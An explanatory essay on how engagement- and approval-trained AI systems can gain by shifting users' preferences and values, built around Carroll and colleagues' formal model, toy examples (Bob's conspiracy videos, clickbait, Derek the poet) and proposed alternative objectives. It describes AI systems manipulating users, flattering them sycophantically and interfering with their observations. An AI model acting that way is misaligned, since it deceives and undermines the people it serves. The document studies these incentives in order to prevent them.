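# How AI Systems Change What People Want, and When That Corrupts Values in the Long Run

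## Preferences, values and the claim that AI could corrupt them

Many AI systems learn from signs that people are pleased, such as clicks, good ratings and agreement. Such a system can do well by giving people what they already want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, worry that changing people's wants in this way could do lasting damage to what they care about, first in individuals and eventually across whole societies.

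*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then asks it to forget all that and order her fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose that its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she stops worrying, eats what she likes and is truly satisfied.

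When she made the original request, Alice might have found this horrifying and called it manipulation, but by the end she has no complaint. Asking her then whether she is happy with the assistant will not settle whether it was manipulation, because the assistant's influence helped produce her answer.

### What exactly changed in Alice

Psychologists distinguish several things that everyday speech runs together when people talk about what someone "wants".

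| Term | Meaning | Alice's version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Something a person takes to be true | Fast food is making her illness worse |
| Attitude | A liking or dislike for a particular thing | She likes burgers |
| Preference | A ranking of options that a person acts on or reports | Tonight she would rather have a burger than a salad |
| Value | A general guiding principle that shapes judgements across many situations | Looking after her health matters to her, at work and on holiday as much as at dinner |
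| Value priority | The weight a value has, relative to others, in one particular judgement | At the end of a bad day, pleasure counts for more than health |

The assistant could have led Alice to the same dinner order by changing any of these. If it persuaded her that fast food is harmless, a doctor could correct her, and her old preference might return. If it left her beliefs alone but led her to care less about her health in general, no fact would restore that preference. The change would also affect decisions unrelated to dinner, such as whether she takes her medicine.

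The line between preferences and values is not sharp. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats values as the most abstract of four layers of preference, above passing wants, practical goals and a person's sense of identity. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose model of human values is among the most influential, classes them as beliefs bound up with feeling. His *Understanding values* (2022) lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. One axis runs between openness to change and conservation, the other between self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) and self-transcendence (the welfare of others). People everywhere hold some version of all ten but rank them differently. Schwartz adds that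 people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions. They notice them mostly when a choice brings two values they cherish into conflict, so a person could easily miss a change in her own ranking.

Psychologists often measure how people rank their values with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The revised version has 57 short portraits of people, three for each of nineteen narrower values, and respondents rate how much each portrait is like them, from 1 to 6. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating, since someone who gives everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives everything a 3. The adjusted scores sum to roughly zero, so when the score for one value rises, others have to fall. A reported drop in concern for others may therefore only reflect a rise in another value.

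A recent experiment with this questionnaire shows how much depends on what "values moved" means. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, one of them about whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay put with a partner. After each dilemma, participants filled in a third of the questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and forbade the model to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked with a model moved towards personal and away from social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), mainly because self-enhancement rose. By the third dilemma, which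 everyone did without AI in the same session of about half an hour, the difference was close to zero.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's momentary priorities, but not that it changes their values. It also had no group that talked to another person, and a chat with a friend might have had the same effect. Still, the effects of brief interventions sometimes last. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute intervention whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later, but unlike the chatbots, it was designed to change people's values.

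A small change in a person's values can have larger effects, because attitudes partly depend on values. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe an experiment in which attacking the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly. They also report that people in Brazil, India and the UK thought of quite different examples of equality, such as treating all children alike, equal pay for women and abolishing racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to give the same example. Questionnaires can therefore miss a change in values, because someone could give equality the highest rating for years while an assistant gradually changed what she thinks equality requires.

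### How the systems learn from people

A recommender system decides which of a platform's items a person sees first and next. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the process in four stages, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough filter picks 500 or so candidates that might interest the user. A ranking model gives each candidate a score, and a last pass adjusts the list, for instance so that one account does not fill it. The score is a weighted sum of predictions, mostly about what the user will do. A simplified version looks like this:

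Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Two posts might differ only in the first three terms. If the first has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and no chance of a comment, those terms add up to 0.3. If the second has a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a share and a 10% chance of a comment, they add up to 0.85, so the second post ranks higher. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) gives the same kind of formula with fifteen predicted actions, and puts negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports.

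What such a score measures is usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that platforms choose engagement signals as indicators of value, but that these signals never match value completely. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), one reason is that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns little about what people would choose on reflection.

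A ranking model of this kind predicts the next reaction and does not plan. Reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and error, adds planning. At each step the system takes an action based on its current state, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to a high total reward. The aim is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over a set number of steps, called the optimization horizon. In a feed, the state might be the user's recent history, the action the next video and the reward a click. If the horizon is one step, the best video is the one most likely to get a click now. Over a thousand steps, a video that gets no click now can still be the best choice if it turns the user into someone who clicks more later.

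To build a chat assistant, developers first train a language model to predict text, then collect people's judgements of answers, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point about 73% and a gap of two about 88%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that score highly. They can also use feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. Both kinds of feedback record whether someone approved of an answer when they read it, but not whether that person would have approved a month earlier or was right to approve. One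 known result of training on approval is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Both kinds of system reach a large part of humanity. Billions of people use social media feeds every day. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The number of people may be lower because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (Radar Digital, 2026) discusses.

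### Five claims

The worry about the long run, in its full form, consists of five claims.

1. Incentive: changing people's preferences helps a system to meet its objective, so that the best strategies available to it involve doing so.
2. Effect: systems in use do change what people prefer or value.
3. Persistence: the changes outlast the interaction.
4. Accumulation: across many people the changes add up and do not cancel out.
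5. Harm that is hard to undo: the result is bad, and people cannot easily go back.

Each of these can hold without the next, so evidence for one does not establish the rest. An objective may favour changing people even when the system is not capable enough to do it, or when people resist. An effect can also appear with no sign of an incentive. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the chatbots were instructed to leave the decision to the participant, but participants' priorities still shifted. The incentive still matters, because there is reason to expect an effect that raises a system's score to grow as systems improve, and no particular reason to expect this of an accidental side effect.

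The same experiment found an effect that did not last. This is only partly reassuring, because a temporary change in values can do lasting harm to someone's life, even though it does not count as value corruption. A person who accepts a job in another city during ten minutes of unusual ambition lives with the move long after her priorities have returned to normal. Someone who consults an assistant about every big decision may make all of them while their priorities are temporarily shifted.

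Even slight changes in individual users' values can shift a whole society if they all go in the same direction. If half the users of an assistant instead became permanently more traditional and the other half less so, by equal amounts, everyone would change but the average would not. Hanel and colleagues report the view, held by some, that a society's values are too deeply embedded in its social and ecological circumstances for anyone to change deliberately, and note that others have challenged it. They also mention that conservation values rose among young Europeans after the 2008 financial crisis, so large shocks can apparently shift a generation. Whether AI is a shock of that kind is an empirical question that the number of users does not settle.

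Even a large, lasting, society-wide change in values could be an improvement, or a mistake that the next generation corrects. The most serious worry is value lock-in, in which a whole civilization's values can no longer change. Evidence that a feed shifted some people's opinions falls far short of evidence for lock-in.

### What counts as corruption

A working definition of value corruption is a lasting change for the worse in what people or societies value, produced by a process that gives no good reason to trust the result. Someone who becomes crueller after reading widely and arguing with friends doesn't meet this definition, because there was nothing wrong with how she reached her new values. Nor does someone whom a feed makes kinder by playing on her insecurities, because her values happened to improve. The definition includes the process because selecting for engagement and approval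 favours whatever keeps people clicking or content, and a value's tendency to do that is no evidence that it is good.

Influencing what people want is not wrong in itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less, mostly with wide approval. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. The question helped to create the desire, but few people would object to it. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling acceptable influence from objectionable influence, such as whether the person could question and reverse the change.

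Defining "worse" is even harder. If the earlier self is the judge, Alice is protected, but a bigot's assistant would have to treat his later tolerance as damage. If the later self is the judge, any manipulation is acceptable as long as it works completely. An outside standard avoids both problems but raises the question of who sets it. That question is especially hard for a whole civilization, since many people in the eighteenth century would have seen corruption in changes that most people now regard as moral progress. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer to whose preferences should count when preferences change, but they are cautiously hopeful because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

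## Why an optimizer can gain by changing what people want

Anyone who assumes that people's wants are fixed can easily overlook that a system could gain by changing them. Economists made this assumption for much of the twentieth century. Carroll and colleagues recount that John Harsanyi asked in 1953 how to judge people's welfare when their tastes vary, but few economists took up the question. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that differences in taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour. AI researchers mostly kept the assumption that wants are fixed. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function that stays the same even when the person using the system changes.

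### The argument in *Human Compatible*

Doubts grew once feeds began to learn from their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites statements of the problem by Albanie and colleagues (2017), Krueger and colleagues (2020), and Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021). One of the best-known versions is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, Russell argues that the way for a feed to maximize clicks is to change people's preferences so that their clicks become more predictable, rather than just to show them what they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

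Suppose Ann clicks on 30% of the political posts she sees and 30% of the cooking posts, while Ben clicks on 60% of the political posts and none of the cooking posts. On a feed that mixes the two equally, each clicks 30% of the time. If the feed instead picks the kind of post that gets the most clicks from each user, Ann still clicks 30% of the time, but Ben now clicks 60%. Turning Ann into someone like Ben would therefore double her clicks, even though she would like no more of the platform's content than before. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives two other reasons why some preferences produce more engagement: a platform may have more content to satisfy them, and they may be stronger.

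Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind in order to maximize its reward, a line that *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives as its origin. This is a claim about what feeds actually do, not just what they have an incentive to do. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...* calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it. Later formal work, some of it co-authored by Russell, shows only that the incentive exists under certain conditions.

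Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes Russell's remedy, which is to stop giving machines fixed goals. Instead, they should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what these are. This uncertainty is meant to keep them looking to people for guidance. But a machine might alter the preferences it is trying to learn. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* reports that Russell also asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become someone who prefers B.

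An assistant can have an incentive to manipulate a person even when it shares her goals exactly. *Observation Interference in...* (2024) analyses games in which a human and an assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. If the human tends to choose better options but sometimes errs, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what she observes. This would change what she knows, not necessarily what she prefers, but it is also a way to raise the score by acting on her.

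### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a video feed |
|---|---|---|
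| S | The possible states of the outside world | Which videos are available |
| Θ | The possible cognitive states of the person | Trusting or disillusioned |
| A | The actions open to the system | Which video to show next |
| T | The probability of each next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′, given the current s and θ and the action a | How likely a video is to leave the user disillusioned |
| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step from s to s′ by action a | How much a trusting user values that video |

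This model adds θ, the state of the person that determines how they score events. In the ordinary model, actions change only the outside world, and the same function R scores everything. Here an action can also move the person from θ to θ′, where they may score the same events differently. In each state, the person also has opinions about times when they are in another state. For example, a man can say today how bad it would be for a feed to show him conspiracy videos next year, even if by then he would enjoy them.

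A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how they score events, such as beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods for learning from human feedback cannot reliably separate preferences from everything else. They do not think that losing interest in breakfast after eating it should generally count as a change in someone's reward function. A proof that a system has an incentive to change θ therefore does not prove that it has an incentive to change anyone's values.

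One could instead treat the person's mind as part of the outside world and keep a single reward function that depends on it. The mathematics works, but this leaves open whose judgement counts at each step. The most natural answer is that each moment counts as the person judges it at that moment. This is real-time reward, and over an optimization horizon of H steps it comes to

U = the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

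A system that maximizes the total of the scores people give each moment as they live it can raise that total either by acting better or by changing people so that they give higher scores. The objective sounds fair because it lets people judge for themselves. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning maximize something close to it, since each click records what the user likes at the time of the click.

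### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example is Bob, who starts in a "natural" state in which he objects to conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in an "influenced" state in which he wants more, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores the conspiracy content −100, and influenced Bob scores it +100. The scores for doing nothing are +10 from the natural self and −100 from the influenced self; these come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

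If the system shows conspiracy content at all H steps, natural Bob judges the first step and influenced Bob judges the rest. The total reward is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Doing nothing at every step gives 10H. Influencing Bob therefore gives more reward when 90H is greater than 200, which is true when there are three or more steps.

| Horizon H | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
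| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |
| 100 | 9,800 | 1,000 |

The threshold would still be three steps if doing nothing earned zero. A similar incentive exists without a fixed number of steps. Many learning systems run indefinitely and give each step a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With Bob's scores, influence earns a higher weighted total when that fraction is greater than 0.55, so even a system that discounts the future steeply would have an incentive to influence him.

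Natural Bob would score the whole conspiracy policy at −100H and inaction at 10H, while influenced Bob would score them at 100H and −100H. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Real-time reward resolves the disagreement by using natural Bob's preferences for one step and influenced Bob's for all the others, and the system's own action determines which preferences are used.

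Adding up the votes also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are equivalent to 100 points from the other. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by ten, he still ranks everything as before, but the total for influence becomes −100 + 10(H − 1), which is less than 10H at every horizon, so the incentive disappears. If the scale of each Bob's scores is only a convention, we can't use the sum to determine what is good for him.

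Real-time reward could account for natural Bob's dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist by making his penalty for the first video grow with the number of years he would spend as one, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep raising their scores forever. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which the two selves agree. In one state a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the other she scores them 25 and 20, so she always prefers inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence moves her into the state with the higher scores. Maximizing real-time reward therefore means influencing her, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

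These objections count against real-time reward as a measure of welfare, but even if they are correct, the system still has an incentive to change what people want. A platform that counts clicks adds this year's clicks to next year's, whether or not the two are comparable as measures of the user's welfare. A system that maximizes the total can gain from anything that raises it.

The incentive also doesn't imply that the influence is bad. In an example mathematically identical to Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she objects to the nudge, but once energized, she wants more of them. Someone might reasonably side with natural Bob and with energized Diana, but no rule based only on the scores can favor both, because the scores are the same in the two examples.

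### Influence compared with what?

People change whether or not a system acts on them, so to identify its influence one needs to know how they would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume a policy of inaction, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. The sequence of cognitive states that the person would go through under it, with its probabilities, is her natural evolution. A policy π influences her if it leads to different probabilities:

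P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. A single optimal policy that leaves the person alone is enough to rule the incentive out. If Bob gave inaction zero points, influence and inaction would tie at zero over two steps, so an optimal system could leave him alone. Over three steps, influence would score higher than inaction, so the incentive would exist.

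The definition also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy ignores people's preferences, but if random behaviour happens to shift them, the objective still counts as creating an influence incentive. Under a narrower definition from earlier work, an incentive exists only if the system could achieve a different score if it could set the person's preferences directly, so the random system has none. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because accidental influence can also do harm. That is sensible for a safety check, but it groups accidental side effects with influence that raises the score, and influence that raises the score is more likely to grow as systems improve.

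### Why influence pays in the long run

Bob's scores are invented, so it is natural to ask how special his case is. Carroll and colleagues answer with a theorem about real-time reward. It applies when the following conditions hold:

- The model is finite, and chance plays no part in it.
- The person has exactly two cognitive states, one before influence and one after.
- The system can reach a situation in which it can take the action that influences her.
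- Once influenced, she never changes back.
- Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step from the influenced person than any policy can earn by leaving her uninfluenced.

Under these conditions, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof relies on influence causing a one-off loss but a recurring gain. The system may need several steps to reach a situation where it can exert influence, and may lose points both on the way and in the act of influence itself. This total loss, C, does not grow with the horizon, H. Afterwards the system gains g points per step on average, so over H steps it gains about gH, which exceeds C once H is greater than C/g. Because the model is assumed to be finite and deterministic, any fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle of states and so has a definite long-run average of points per step.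 The early loss does not affect that average, because it shrinks towards zero when spread over more and more steps.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies. The system gets 100 points per step from influenced Bob and 10 from natural Bob, a gain of 90. The initial loss from influencing him is 200 points, so the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2.

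How much the theorem implies for real systems depends mainly on its last condition, that an influenced person yields more reward. The theorem assumes this and works out what follows. "Long enough" can also be very long. If changing someone lost a feed 1,000 clicks and then gained it one extra click per hundred videos, it would take 100,000 videos to make up the loss. But people can change in countless ways, and a system has an incentive to influence them if it can bring about even one change that increases its reward.

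### Longer and shorter horizons

A longer horizon has three effects, so it doesn't follow that designers should keep it short. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to produce gains, and makes its delayed losses count. All three effects appear in another invented case from the paper's appendix. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence takes two steps and loses 10 points at each. It then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on, until the rewards become negative.

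| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Too short to change the person |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Change is possible but does not pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Change pays for the first time |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Change still pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Change no longer pays |

If training episodes last only one step, the system can never carry out the two-step plan, and so cannot learn it. The same holds for anything else that takes more than one step, whether teaching someone a difficult subject or slowly manipulating her. With two to five steps, the system could change the person but would not have time to recover the cost. Influence pays off with six to fifteen steps, but from sixteen steps on, the declining payments make it a losing strategy again. The pattern may never settle down as episodes get longer. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence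 is optimal only when the number of steps is odd.

Clickbait is a more realistic case in which delayed losses matter. In their model, a misleading headline gets more engagement than honest news but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers her later engagement. As an invented example, suppose a trusting user gives honest news 5 points of engagement and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned user gives everything 1. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. One that looks ten steps ahead finds that starting with clickbait gets 8 + 9 = 17 points, while honest news throughout gets 50. It will show honest news for nine steps and clickbait at the tenth, when it has no later engagement to lose.

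By the broad definition, the one-step system has an influence incentive, because all of its optimal policies leave the user disillusioned. But it gains from the click, and would do even better if she kept her trust. In other cases, a one-step system gains from the change itself. If people rate a chat assistant's answer only after reading it, an answer can get a higher rating by persuading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one can understand sycophancy this way.

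YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and they report that the test succeeded. They also warn, with a hypothetical example, that a longer horizon could replace the incentive to show clickbait with an incentive to addict users, because building a compulsive viewing habit takes many steps. A longer horizon also captures only the costs that eventually lower the reward. If conspiracy videos end Bob's marriage and he watches more of them as a result, a system that maximizes his viewing will be rewarded for the divorce, however long its horizon.

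Designers may not know how far ahead their system effectively optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose whichever video had the best predicted result, with no planning, but the result it predicted was how long the user would keep watching during the whole session. The developers of such a system repeatedly retrain the predictor on the sessions the system has produced, then use the new predictions to choose videos. Each round of predictions therefore reflects what the previous version showed later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy that explicit planning over the whole session would find. By this argument, the system's effective horizon is the longest horizon of any measure it predicts.

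Such measures have tended to cover longer periods. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) describe how Netflix moved from customers' ratings of DVDs to engagement, and eventually to retention, or whether people remain customers. Unlike a rating of one film, retention can depend on months of recommendations. A system that predicts retention could therefore learn to favour films that change what subscribers enjoy, even if nobody designed it to plan ahead.

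### Applying the model to systems in use

The definition of influence requires a policy of inaction, but it is unclear what inaction would be for a system that people already use every day. Researchers who study whether feeds amplify certain content face the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers most often use a reverse chronological feed as the baseline, but have also used other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. The 2022 paper treats random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender. None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed shows more from people who post often, and a random one shows users many things they would never have looked for. For a chat assistant, inaction could mean silence, a refusal or a page of search results. Even taking one person off a platform does not fully remove its influence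 on her, because she still lives among people who use it.

The choice of what counts as inaction can change whether a system has an influence incentive. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as inaction, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, the one-step system would have no influence incentive, while a longer-horizon system that restored users' trust would have one. They reply that the definition is still useful for theory, and that designers have more reason for caution when they find it hard to say what inaction would mean. In practice, one can often avoid the problem by comparing two versions of a system, for example with and without a reward for retention. This shows the effect of adding the reward, but not how the platform as a whole has changed people.

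Even when an incentive is well defined, it describes only what an optimal policy would do, and training may not find one. To discover the strategy that works on Bob, a system has to show him conspiracy videos, keep going until later gains make up for the initial loss, and connect those gains with the earlier videos. With real users, the gain might be a few clicks a month, which would be hard to detect because their lives and the available content are also changing. Filters and other adjustments to the ranking may weaken the effect further. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that most deployed recommenders still optimized only the immediate response, although retraining can make some of them effectively optimize over a longer period.

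A system does not need to understand anyone's mind to overcome these obstacles. If users who happened to see more of a certain kind of video clicked more in the following weeks, the system can learn by trial and error to favour such videos without representing preferences. More data and better training methods also make weak, delayed effects easier to find, but whether those effects exist depends on how people respond. The model assumes a response in which a single step is enough to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, whereas real people may resist, lose interest or leave the platform.

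According to the 2022 paper, no one had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. In a simulation, researchers know exactly what each user prefers and how those preferences change, so they can at least check whether training produces strategies like the one that works on Bob.

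## Objectives meant to remove the incentive

Under real-time reward, a system can change the preferences that will be used to score its later actions. An obvious remedy is to decide in advance which preferences count. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward. In the table below, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. Σ sums over all steps up to the horizon H, and θ₀, θₜ and θ_H are the person's states at the start, at step t and at the end. Where outcomes are uncertain, the system maximizes the expected value.

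| Objective | What the system maximizes | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living each moment judges it | Pays for turning people into higher scorers |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Later preferences don't count, so there seems to be nothing to gain by changing them | Holds people to old preferences, or serves those preferences at their later selves' expense |
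| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Pays for any influence that the final self approves of |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(θ, t) | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Ignores what the person actually becomes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave θ to evolve as it would under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves only inaction |
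| One-step reward | R(θₜ, t) for the next step alone | The system cannot plan to influence anyone | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | Serves the person's best or wisest self | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No version of the person would rather the system did nothing | Often leaves only inaction |

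### Derek the poet

Optimizing initial reward can go wrong, even though it looks like the safest choice because it holds the system to what the person wanted before the system had any influence. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet.

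In the paper, unhappy Derek scores each step as a poet at −10. To compare the objectives, suppose that ambitious Derek would score each such step at +10, and that both would score a step without poetry at 0. Suppose also that persuading him takes one step, and that he returns to his old life and ambition if the encouragement stops. If the assistant persuades him in the first of ten steps and keeps encouraging him, he spends nine steps as a poet. Ambitious Derek, whose scores determine the initial reward, gives this plan 90, while unhappy Derek gives it −90. Both give inaction 0. An assistant that maximizes initial reward will therefore persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him.

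Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage Derek for nine steps and stop at the tenth. He then ends up as ambitious as he was at the start, looks back on nine miserable steps of poetry, and gives them a reward of 90. Natural shifts reward doesn't protect him either, because it scores his whole life by the ambition he would have kept if left alone. Real-time reward, despite its faults, leaves him in peace.

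However, satisfying a preference can require changing it. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two. That earns a perfect score of 0 by his original standard, but Charlie, now anxious and falling short of three, scores it at −5.

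### Reward lock-in

A system that serves people's initial preferences can also keep them from changing when they otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Suppose a system first records Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. If he later loses interest, the system best satisfies the recorded preferences by drawing him back in. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

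A cooking game shows that lock-in can happen without anything sinister. The human player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups on plates, and she comes to enjoy whichever task she does. At first she cares only about plates. After she handles one onion, her enjoyment is split equally between the two tasks. A robot partner that maximizes her initial reward has reason to keep her from handling onions, even when her help with them would raise the team's score. Once she enjoys onions, she might spend less time on plates, and her initial reward gives no value to the new enjoyment.

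Relearning her preferences from time to time might not help, because if the robot has kept her away from onions, she will report the same preferences as before. Reward lock-in is much smaller in scope than value lock-in, since it concerns one person while she uses one system. Carroll and colleagues note that the two could overlap if such systems were pervasive and people used them for long enough.

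### Handing judgement to someone else

Final reward avoids this by evaluating everything according to the person's final preferences, but the AI can corrupt those preferences. Even with a horizon of one step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns a reward of 100 by his new preferences, while leaving him alone earns only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of chat assistants, which also rewards answers for persuading the people who rate them.

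Natural shifts reward scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for growing up and changing one's mind, but gives the system no credit for helping anyone improve faster or further. It can also miss damage that would show up in a simple measure of engagement. In the earlier clickbait example, the user would have stayed trusting if shown honest news, the default. Ten rounds of clickbait therefore count as 8 points each, or 80, against 50 for news. She actually gives only 17, because the first round disillusions her. The system keeps showing clickbait because its objective uses the points she would give if she were still trusting.

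A designer might instead privilege a particular set of preferences, such as those the person would have if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. The resulting judgements will be right if the choice is right, but no one can ask this ideal person what she wants, and the designer has to decide what counts as ideal. Even a good choice doesn't prevent influence. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition, Derek still ends up a miserable poet.

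ParetoUD gives each of a person's possible selves a veto, so it doesn't have to choose among them. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if every self the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Because each self compares policies only on its own scale, no one has to decide whether 100 points from influenced Bob equal 100 from natural Bob.

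The rule permits some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor of either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. Such agreement is rare, and the rule also gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including those that only manipulation would produce. A fanatical version of Taylor might therefore block help that every likely version would welcome.

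Agreement among all versions of a person is not always reassuring. In Charlie's case, ParetoUD recommends frightening him into drinking more. Each version of Charlie prefers two units to one, because it applies its own level of worry equally to both options and the worry cancels out. No version objects, yet Charlie's actual score falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

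### Leaving out the gain from changed preferences

A designer could also let the system earn reward in the ordinary way, but subtract whatever it earned by changing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for what they call "delicate" parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. It would be difficult and perhaps unethical to specify which beliefs a system should promote, so they try to give it no reason to steer beliefs at all.

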